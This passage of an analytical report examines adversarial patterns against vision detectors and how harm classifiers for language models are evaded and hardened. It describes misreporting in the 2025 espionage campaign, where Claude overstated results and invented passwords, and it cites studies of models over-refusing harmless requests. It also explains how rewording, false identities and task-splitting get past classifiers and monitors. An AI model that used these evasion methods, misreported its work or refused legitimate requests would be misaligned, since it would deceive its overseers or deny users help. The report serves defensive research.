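A demonstration can also overstate how well a pattern works by testing it only on the image it was designed for. When the researchers designed a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, every pattern succeeded on its own image. A single decal designed for all vehicles and viewpoints succeeded on 41.7% of the same images. An opponent who prints a decal before knowing where the drone will be needs one that works from many viewpoints.

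### Why a control of equal size matters

Any sheet on a vehicle's roof can make a detector miss the vehicle simply by covering part of it. Shrestha and colleagues therefore repeated every simulated test with an ordinary, unoptimised cargo marking of the same size and subtracted its success rate from the pattern's.

Subtracting the plain marking's success rate removed most of the apparent effect on some detectors. On one of them, the optimised decal succeeded 5.3% of the time and the plain marking 4.9%, so optimisation added 0.4 percentage points. Across the four detectors, the plain marking accounted for between about a third and nine-tenths of the raw success rate. On a model that finds objects from a text description, the plain marking alone worked on about a third of vehicles. But on the segmentation model used to design the decal, the plain marking succeeded on 0.1% of vehicles and the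 optimised decal on 12.7%, so almost all of the effect came from the optimised pattern.

In Woo and Lee's tests, a random pattern on the roof cut the detector's accuracy from 56.2% to 20.0%, nearly three-quarters of the drop that the optimised pattern achieved. Woo and Lee attribute the loss of accuracy mainly to optimisation. Their objectness scores support this, but the accuracy figures for the roof do not. They report no results for a printed random pattern, so it is unclear how much of the effect outdoors came from the design and how much from having a large sheet of paper on the car.

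The owner of a filter should care whether the optimised pattern caused the detector's failure or an ordinary sheet would have had much the same effect. If an ordinary sheet accounts for most of the effect, an opponent needs neither a copy of the model nor any skill, and training the detector to resist optimised patterns might leave the larger weakness unfixed.

### Tests on commercial cars

Outsiders can rarely test an armed drone's detector, but they can rent cars that read road signs. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 on the roof of a parking structure. They reproduced three published methods for hiding signs from detectors, designed patterns against two publicly available detectors, and drove the cars towards altered stop signs and 25 mph signs. They had no access to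 the cars' software, so a pattern could succeed only if it transferred to a system it was not designed against.

They tried 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, three times each. In 28 of them, the car recognised the sign every time. The other two succeeded on all three attempts, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer between models in the papers that introduced the methods. Published rates were a poor guide to which method would work. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

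Part of the explanation may be that some cars remember signs they have recognized. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. A pattern meant to hide a sign from such a car fails if the car recognizes the sign even for a moment. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results on this basis, the success rates of some methods that had seemed to hide signs 50% to 90% of the time fell to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full access to the model.

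Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. The one car that did not remember signs resisted all six attacks on it, and the car that failed had a memory. The cars also drove unusually slowly, at 5 mph. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres to a sign at 5 mph, but under four seconds at 30 mph, so a pattern would have to fool it for much less time on a real road. However, a camera that is moving faster also blurs the pattern.

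### The stop-sign dispute

The argument about road signs began in 2017, when Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues reported that posters and stickers on stop signs made a classifier misread the signs. They cropped each picture to the sign, shrank it to 32 by 32 pixels and gave it to the classifier. A car first has to find the sign in the scene, which requires a detector.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two widely used detectors on pictures and videos from the team that had altered the signs. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues argued that the team's close cropping had removed most of the variation in distance and angle that a pattern must survive on a road. Detectors also draw their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern reaches the labelling stage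 slightly shifted or rescaled each time. The paper argued that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, but did not claim that this was impossible.

Within months, researchers had found ways to fool detectors too. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* appeared in December 2017. In spring 2018, *ShapeShifter* described altered stop signs that fooled an off-the-shelf detector, although a person would probably notice the alterations. Eykholt's team conceded that its original patterns were not enough to fool detectors and adapted the method. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a stop sign, and inconspicuous stickers that made it detect signs that were not there.

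Both sides were partly right, because the first signs did not fool detectors but better ones could. The method used to make the first signs, which had a transfer rate of 18.9%, later fooled one commercial car but failed on the others.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions the practical value of such attacks, since designing an adversarial stop sign takes expertise, whereas anyone can put a bag over a sign or knock it down. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones even if nobody attacks it.

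### Tyres, somersaults and a cardboard box

In war, too, the best-known attempts to confuse machine vision are crude. In 2023, satellite images showed Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across their wings and fuselages. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* describes the tyres as a defence against missiles that Ukraine had begun to use, which find their targets by comparing infrared camera images with stored ones. A wing covered in tyres no longer matches the stored outline. Some observers thought instead that the tyres were a shield against small drones.

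Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, discussed the tyres at a public event in 2024, saying that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above when there are tyres on its wings. The War Zone treated this as official confirmation of Russia's purpose, but her remark only supports a claim about vision models in general. She gave no error rate and did not describe a test against a particular missile. No measurements of the tyres' effect are public, so nobody outside the armed forces can say whether they have saved any aircraft.

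Moore was more concerned about how quickly an army can adapt. She wanted the people using a model to be able to label new pictures and retrain it themselves. She pointed out that if labelling and retraining take six months, the enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day.

The defence analyst Paul Scharre recounts a second story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, about a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a robot to detect people by having Marines walk around it, then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted for some 300 metres, two who crept up under a cardboard box, and one who dressed as a fir tree. This is an anecdote about one early system, with no control and no published data, but the failure is easy to explain. The training examples showed people walking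 and did not include anyone moving under a box.

Like optimised patterns, these tricks exploit the classifier's reliance on whatever features helped it during training. People recognise a bomber with tyres on it because they know that the tyres do not change what it is.

The Marines found a weakness by common sense rather than calculation, so they needed no copy of the model, no printer and no simulated viewing conditions. Their disguises did not depend on the details of one network, so they might also have worked on another network with similar training data, although nobody tested this. But people can usually see through such disguises, and an owner who spots them can collect examples and retrain the network.

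Crude methods also give the opponent less control over which error the classifier makes. Tyres and boxes mostly hide things from it. To get a particular false answer, the opponent usually has to make a likeness, as Russia did when it painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac, and such a decoy may fool people as well. An optimised pattern like the one on the turtle figurine can, at least in principle, make the filter wrongly approve an action for no reason that anyone watching can see.

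Decoys that copy only an object's appearance may become less effective as armies combine more sources of information. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because advanced algorithms would quickly discount it. He thought a decoy would also have to imitate a real aircraft's signature and the daily activity around it.

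### What DARPA plans to measure

Optimised patterns have a much thinner battlefield record than tyres. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army lieutenant colonel who manages DARPA's SABER programme, told prospective contractors in March 2025 that adversarial attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" (Bastian, 2025, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*). DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most demonstrations took place in laboratories, where the researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. The lack of field evidence leaves the size of the danger unknown.

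SABER is meant to test how well such patterns work outside the laboratory by attacking real systems in realistic conditions. Its red team, a group that plays the enemy, will combine physical objects such as patterns and decoys with hacking, electronic warfare and attacks designed for the AI itself. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian said that earlier work had focused too much on the model and neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings.

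The plan has two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. The ground vehicle may carry thermal cameras, radar and laser ranging as well as an ordinary camera, whereas the drone has an ordinary camera and perhaps a thermal one. A printed pattern that changes only visible colours should therefore have a better chance against the drone.

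Bastian proposes to score the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

where P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to one. A higher R is better for the red team. Suppose, with invented numbers and equal weights, that an optimised pattern cuts a vehicle's speed to 40% of normal but scores 0.8 for both time and cost. R is then 1.5. Some junk on the track that cuts the speed only to 60%, but scores 0.1 for time and cost, earns 3.75. On this measure, tyres could beat a sophisticated pattern even if they did less damage.

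The programme has moved slowly since the announcement. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February 2026. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. No results from the exercises appear to be public as of early December 2026.

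When results arrive, they may reveal little about wrongful approvals, because the main measure for the drone is how often it fails to complete its mission. A drone fails if it turns back because a pattern has hidden its target, but also if it fires at a farmer's truck. Unless DARPA records the two separately, the failure rate will not distinguish lost opportunities to strike from unlawful killings.

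## How rewording a request changes a harm classifier's verdict

Harm classifiers, which developers often call guardrails or guard models, receive a request exactly as the user typed it, and the user can always reword it and try again. By contrast, a printed pattern meant to fool an image classifier has to work despite distance, glare and the limits of a printer.

### From text to scores

A typical harm classifier splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A neural network combines these lists, so that each word's effect depends on its neighbours, and produces one list h for the whole text. For each prohibited category k, such as malware or self-harm, the classifier then computes

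zₖ = wₖ·h + bₖ and sₖ = 1/(1 + e^(−zₖ))

where the weights wₖ and the constant bₖ come from training. The score sₖ lies between 0 and 1, and zₖ is the same score in log-odds. The filter blocks the text if any sₖ reaches the threshold for its category. Other classifiers are language models that write their verdict in words, and the score can then be the probability that the model gives to the word "unsafe".

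A request passes the filter only if it scores below every category's threshold, so each added category can block more harmless requests. If ten categories each flagged a different 1% of harmless requests, the filter would block 10% of them.

The effect of wording is easiest to see in a cruder classifier that only adds up word weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its self-harm total starts at −2.0 in log-odds, and that "lethal" adds 2.1, "dose" adds 0.8, "highest" adds 0.1 and "safe" subtracts 0.9. A nurse who wants to avoid an overdose asks for the lethal dose of a drug. The total is 0.9, which converts to a score of 0.71, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 blocks her request. If she asks for the highest safe dose for the same reason, the total is −2.0, the score is 0.12, and she gets an answer.

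### Why a classifier learns the usual wording

A harm classifier learns from example texts that people or other models have labelled. If nearly every training text that mentions malware is harmful, the classifier can label nearly all of them correctly from that word alone, so training does little to make it learn anything subtler. Image classifiers learn non-robust features in much the same way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) tries to remove this shortcut by pairing each harmful subject with a harmless counterpart that uses the same alarming vocabulary.

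*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) suggests that a model can rely heavily on sensitive words when deciding what to refuse. The researchers used a model to write a harmless partner for each of 150 harmful requests. Each partner kept the sensitive words but asked for something legitimate, such as help with defending a system. A small reasoning model with standard safety training refused 148 of the harmful requests and 142 of the harmless ones. The test covered only one model and was deliberately hard, so the refusal rate on ordinary harmless requests should be much lower.

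Standalone classifiers make similar mistakes. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier's errors included flagging harmless texts that used "charge", "punish" or "burn it down" figuratively. The paper also attributes many of the apparent errors to doubtful labels in the test data.

Individual words only partly explain why a model refuses a request. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests that students made to three chat models while defending computer networks in a sanctioned competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained attack terms such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. But a predictor given only whether a request contained such terms or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572 at telling refused requests from answered ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor given a numerical summary of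 the whole text scored 0.827. The models seem to have reacted to how closely a request resembled harmful ones overall, and alarming words increase that resemblance.

A classifier can identify the purpose of a request and still not base its verdict on it. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained classifiers to write down what the user wanted before giving a verdict. In several cases, two versions of a classifier described the user's goal in nearly the same words but gave opposite verdicts. The version that wrongly flagged the request had apparently relied on keywords instead.

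People also find these judgements difficult. Human annotators labelled requests that the researchers had selected because an earlier classifier was unsure about them. The annotators' agreement was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and their labels matched the original dataset's only 72% of the time. A "wrong" verdict on such a request may just be one that a different annotator would have given.

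### What an opponent can change

An opponent can reword a request without changing its purpose, and a careful enough reader would still find that purpose in the text.

The opponent can also lie about the purpose of a request or who is making it. Careful reading helps much less against a lie, because an honest person could have written the same text.

The opponent can also split one task into requests that each look harmless. Each may be a truthful request for ordinary work, but the harm comes only from combining them.

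Real opponents combine these, and most experiments do not separate them cleanly. An experiment on wording alone must also show that the reworded request keeps its original meaning, and the studies below vary in how well they do this.

### What happens when only the wording changes

The most direct evidence on classifiers concerns the chatbot's answers. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model to paraphrase answers, then ran the originals and the paraphrases through six open classifiers. They counted how often at least one paraphrase moved an answer across the 0.5 threshold between safe and unsafe. This happened for less than 1% of the answers a classifier had confidently rated safe, but for 36% to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the classifier.

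The higher figures may be unreliable. Several are exact fractions such as 50% and 75%, which suggests that few answers fell into the confidently unsafe group, and the check on meaning was weak. The same small model that wrote the paraphrases decided which to keep. When Pinneri and Louizos tested it on sentence pairs that people had rated, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but rejected more than nine in ten of the pairs that were close in meaning. One published example turns a remark about people having to return to their "respective national jurisdictions" into one telling them to go back to their own country. The score fell from 0.50 to 0.02, but the second sentence is a familiar insult and the first is not, so the difference in scores may have been correct.

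The hand-checked examples are more convincing. One classifier gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. Both are refusals, and the second probably scored lower because it contains the word "unsafe".

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (August 2026), Zhou, Yao and colleagues tested five chat models instead of separate classifiers. The results are relevant because a chat model that refuses a request has made its own judgement about harm, though they may not carry over exactly. The researchers prepared five versions of each of 370 harmful requests from public collections: the original, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect phrasing. Every model received identical texts. Claude, which was not one of the tested models,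 judged whether each answer gave useful help with the original harmful aim. The researchers did the same with 250 harmless requests to see how many the models would start refusing once they were reworded.

| Model | Unsafe answer to the original wording | Unsafe answer to at least one of the five wordings | Harmless request answered at first, then refused in another wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
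| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

No single kind of rewording was the most dangerous for every model. Of 20 comparisons with the original wording, six showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those the new wording made the model safer. Rewording mostly changed which requests got through rather than how many. This still helps an opponent, who can try several wordings and needs only one to work.

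Chance does not explain the changes. When the researchers sent the original wording to two of the models five times, using the setting that minimises randomness, none of the 370 verdicts changed.

Claude also checked whether each new version kept the harmful intent, and judged that it did in 92% to 94% of cases for three kinds of rewording but only 82% for indirect phrasing. No person checked these ratings, and the same model scored the answers, so an error of judgement could affect both. The main result is fairly safe from this problem because Claude compared each answer with the original harmful aim, so a version that had become harmless should rarely have produced an answer that counted as unsafe. When the researchers dropped the versions that had lost their harmful intent, the highest figure in the table fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%. The results for harmless requests are more vulnerable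 to rewording errors, because refusing a new version may have been reasonable if it sounded more sinister than the original.

### Harmless paraphrases that models refused

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied only wrongful refusals. They generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 supposedly harmless requests and gave the resulting set of roughly 10,000 to nine chat models. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62.2% for Llama 2 13B, an old model known for caution.

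A refusal rate cannot show whether a model is inconsistent, since a model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore compared each refused request r with the five most similar requests that the same model had answered. For each answered request a, they computed

CS(a, r) = 0.4 × drift + 0.1 × probability shift + 0.5 × perplexity contrast

The drift is the average difference in meaning between corresponding tokens. The other two terms measure how differently the model predicts the two texts. Perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text. A refusal counted as severely confused if the average over the five neighbours reached 0.75. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B both refused about 4.7% of requests, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's.

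That contrast is hard to interpret. The score rises as two requests become less alike, so a high score might mean only that they were never equivalent. The neighbours could also come from anywhere in the collection, including paraphrases of a different request.

The researchers checked meaning less strictly than Zhou and colleagues did. A paraphrase passed if a small model gave it a similarity score of at least 0.60 to the original, where 1 is identical. These scores mostly reflect topic, so a question about preventing a burglary can score as similar to one about committing it. The researchers counted a paraphrase as harmless only if a set of automatic classifiers gave it a middling risk score, between 0.30 and 0.70, so some of the refusals may have been correct. They also counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases like "sorry" or "can't", which a polite and helpful answer may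 contain. The study is decent evidence that models answer some phrasings and refuse similar ones, but the 62.2% figure is probably too high.

### Public test prompts and new ones

A classifier may also do well on a published test because its training data included that test or something very like it. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate classifier overall, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%.

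These figures are not directly comparable, because the public set contained about 500 harmless conversations and the new set almost none. A classifier that lets nearly everything through scores well on harmless conversations. Young's other results make it possible to work out roughly how each classifier did on the harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the public ones and about a third of the new ones, so its drop was real. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught 21% or 22% of the public ones and between 19% and 27% of the new ones, so its apparent drop came almost entirely from the harmless conversations. (The calculation is approximate, partly because the prompt counts in Young's list of sources add up to 1,545.)

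Even Qwen3Guard's drop does not measure sensitivity to wording, because the new prompts were not rewordings of the public ones. Young wrote them to sound professional or otherwise plausible, and labelled 135 of the 145 as prompts that a classifier should block. Annotators agreed closely on the labels, yet some of the examples look harmless. One asks which household chemicals people should never mix. A classifier would arguably be right to let that question through, but the error rates imply that Young expected classifiers to block at least nine of the ten prompts in its group.

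Young also tested different wordings of the classifiers' instructions, which the owner writes and an opponent normally cannot change. Across seven versions, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by one percentage point, while ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

### Lying about the purpose or the person

Cover stories account for many of the harmful requests that classifiers miss. In one test by Ferrao and colleagues, 69% of a classifier's 205 errors were harmful requests that it labeled safe, often because it treated the story around the request as true.

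Stating an identity can also make a refusal more likely. The students in the study by Campbell and colleagues were all entitled to the help they wanted, and some said so. The models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned it mainly when asking for something sensitive, so the researchers removed the claims and sent the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself increased refusals. The models date from 2024, and the researchers detected refusals by matching patterns in the text and counted vague answers as refusals.

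The researchers suspect the models had learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them. If so, false claims have made honest ones less believable.

### Dividing the task

A filter that scores each request separately can miss a harmful task whose parts all fall below the threshold. Adding up the scores doesn't help much, because six parts that score 0.2 each have the same total, 1.2, as six unrelated questions from a network administrator that score 0.2 each. The filter would need to detect how the parts fit together, which is why some classifiers evaluate whole conversations.

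*Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) provides some evidence from AI agents that operate a computer through many small actions. Four language models acting as monitors all caught harmful computer tasks less often than they caught plainly malicious requests, probably because it is hard to infer the purpose of a single action, such as copying image files into a folder. The monitors generally did better when they could also read the agent's written reasoning.

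### The hacking campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* disclosed a campaign in which the attackers both lied about their identity and divided up the task. The company says it detected the campaign in mid-September and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, a version of the company's model that can run software, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

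The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Their software also broke the attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, and gave them to separate instances of Claude that did not see the wider plan. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations.

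The report names no victims, publishes no technical traces that other security teams could look for, and does not explain why the company blames a Chinese state group. It bases the 80% to 90% figure on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but does not show the calculation. Anthropic is also describing the misuse of its own product, which the report recommends for cyber defence. Some details are easier to believe because they are unflattering to the company. Anthropic admits that the deception worked for a time, and that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

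The case is only indirect evidence about harm classifiers, because the operators persuaded the model that did the work, and the report does not specify whether a separate classifier scored their requests or what scores it gave. Anthropic improved its cyber classifiers afterwards, which suggests it thought they should have caught more. The report also does not specify how often Claude refused before complying, so readers can't tell whether the false identity usually worked or the operators kept trying until it did.

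## How harm classifiers are built to withstand rewording

A classifier trained mostly on the usual wording of harmful requests tends to miss unusual wordings, so one remedy is to train it on many wordings of each request. Anthropic took this approach with Constitutional Classifiers, which it introduced in early 2025 to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a set of written rules about what the classifiers should block and allow.

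*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) focuses on universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a person without training cannot tell which answers are wrong. The most successful tester in the study got detailed answers to six out of ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting through all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would raise that chance to nearly 100%.

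### From written rules to training examples

The rules form two lists. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry and describing common medicines. Without the harmless list, the classifier could do well in training by blocking everything about chemistry.

A language model with no safety training writes requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Software then creates variants of these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining these methods. In another step, a model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers also add ordinary harmless questions, so that the training data includes what most people ask. When a new kind of misuse appears, the company can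 edit the rules and generate fresh examples without waiting to collect real ones.

Variety in the training data seems to matter in its own right. Sharma and colleagues held the false-alarm rate fixed and found that classifiers generally caught more attacks when trained on more kinds of rewriting.

### Screening the question and the answer

The 2025 system used one classifier to read the request before the model answered and another to read the answer as the model wrote it. Rewording can hide the purpose of a request, but a useful answer usually still has to contain the dangerous information.

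Users see an answer appear word by word, so the output classifier cannot wait for the end. After each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer as soon as one estimate passes the threshold. The training imitates this. If sₜ is the classifier's score after token t, the prediction that training corrects is

pₜ = (1 − ω)·sₜ + ω·max(s₁, …, sₜ)

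where ω starts at 0 and rises to 1. At the start each token's score counts separately, and by the end only the highest score so far counts, as it does in use. Training on the maximum from the beginning can be unstable, because only one token at a time then affects the classifier's weights.

Sharma and colleagues measured each part's contribution using a sample of prompts from human testers. With only its ordinary safety training, Claude gave a harmful answer to about 14% of them. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16%, probably because the testers had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that they were no longer asking for quite the same thing.

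### The results of February 2025

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. No method drew out answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so this result comes from a filter that was too strict for practical use.

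The best reports mostly reworded a harmful question to look innocent, or drew out very long answers that scored well because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. One report seemed to succeed completely, until the researchers found a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

A revised version, covering only chemical weapons, was far more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing computation by 23.7%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, which is too few to be statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

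Anthropic then let the public attack this kind of system for a week. The 339 participants who got past the first of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal. Unlike real attackers, the participants could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have retrained them once it saw an attack working.

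### Judging an answer in the context of its conversation

Attackers took advantage of the two classifiers checking questions and answers separately. Some split a forbidden question into pieces and scattered them through a longer harmless text, so that the input classifier did not flag it. Others had the model answer in code, for instance calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the output classifier, which checked answers without the questions, did not flag them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes these attacks and a new version of the system designed to counter them.

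Such attacks make the model less capable. On a test of advanced science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers were not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a method that reduces accuracy less.

Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then keeps judging the answer in light of it. A recipe full of food flavourings looks suspicious if the request explained what the flavourings stand for. Human testers found two serious failures in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against separate classifiers, which is less than half the rate. The researchers counted a method as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model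 would give.

These numbers are small enough that, if both designs were equally vulnerable and every attempt had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 failures about a quarter of the time. Testers also found a universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier, but it took 100 hours, while the four they found for the older design took 27 hours on average.

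### A cheap first screen

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. To reduce that cost, the researchers added a smaller classifier that screens every conversation and sends suspicious ones to the larger classifier for a decision. Frequent false alarms from the smaller classifier are acceptable because they only lead to a closer check, which the user never notices.

If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the small one uses about a third of a unit. Roughly a tenth of traffic goes on to the larger one, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. With a newer model and more efficient software, the combined system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier.

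The weakness of any such arrangement is that an attack that gets past the small classifier never reaches the large one. The researchers therefore set the first threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own earlier tests, though this doesn't guarantee that it will catch new kinds of attack.

### Reading the model's activations

The final change replaced the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes text, its layers produce numbers called activations, which the system normally discards after use. The probe turns them into a score with the same kind of weighted sum that an ordinary harm classifier uses in its last step, but the guarded model has already done most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

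Training averages the probe's output over 16 tokens because one stray activation could set off a false alarm. The labels apply to whole conversations, so a conversation that starts innocently and turns harmful is labeled harmful throughout, which would train the probe to flag innocent openings. To prevent this, training gives most weight to the tokens where the probe's harm score is highest.

In the finished system, the probe screens everything and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. The system then combines their log-odds:

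z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker rewords a request until the classifier gives it −1.0, which converts to a score of 0.27. If the probe still gives it 2.0, the weighted total is 0.65 and the combined score is 0.66. The attacker now has to find one text that deceives both the classifier and the probe. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other, so a probe and a classifier are less likely to miss the same attack than two classifiers are. Anthropic also says that a model's internal states are much harder to manipulate than its output. The test results are consistent with that claim but don't confirm it, because the human testers attacked the probe and the classifier together.

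### What 1,700 hours of testing established

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, including their own rebuilt version of the 2025 system.

| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures found by testers | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
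| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold, which still makes the compute needed for filtering almost negligible.

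The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic between December 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic describes it as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that older figure measured extra refusals in a small sample, under rules that covered only chemical weapons. The rebuilt 2025 design in the table refused 0.073% of requests, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The new rate is still low, at 500 refusals per million requests, and some of those requests may have been harmful.

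Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours, but no method that got the system to answer all eight questions in half the detail of an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak was therefore hard to find under that programme's rules, with up to $35,000 on offer, but the testing did not establish that none exists. Testers of the 2025 design found four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, testers making 198,000 attempts would expect to find about one, and would find none about a third of the time.

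A footnote in the paper gives another reason for caution. The bounty testers had also failed to find a method that got fully detailed answers to every question from the design with a small and a large classifier, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort. All this testing concerned weapons of mass destruction, so it is weak evidence of how well a similar filter would recognise requests for help with hacking.

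### An open-weights classifier

Anthropic keeps its classifiers private, but *HaloGuard 1.0*, released in July 2026, applies the same method to a classifier that anyone can download, in sizes of 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. The training data includes both harmful and harmless examples in each of 46 languages, so that the classifier does not learn to treat an unfamiliar language as a sign of an attack.

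On seven public tests, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts on average and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its developers report a better overall score than open classifiers up to 30 times its size. The 4.3% is not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05% because public tests contain many harmless prompts meant to look alarming, while ordinary traffic contains few.

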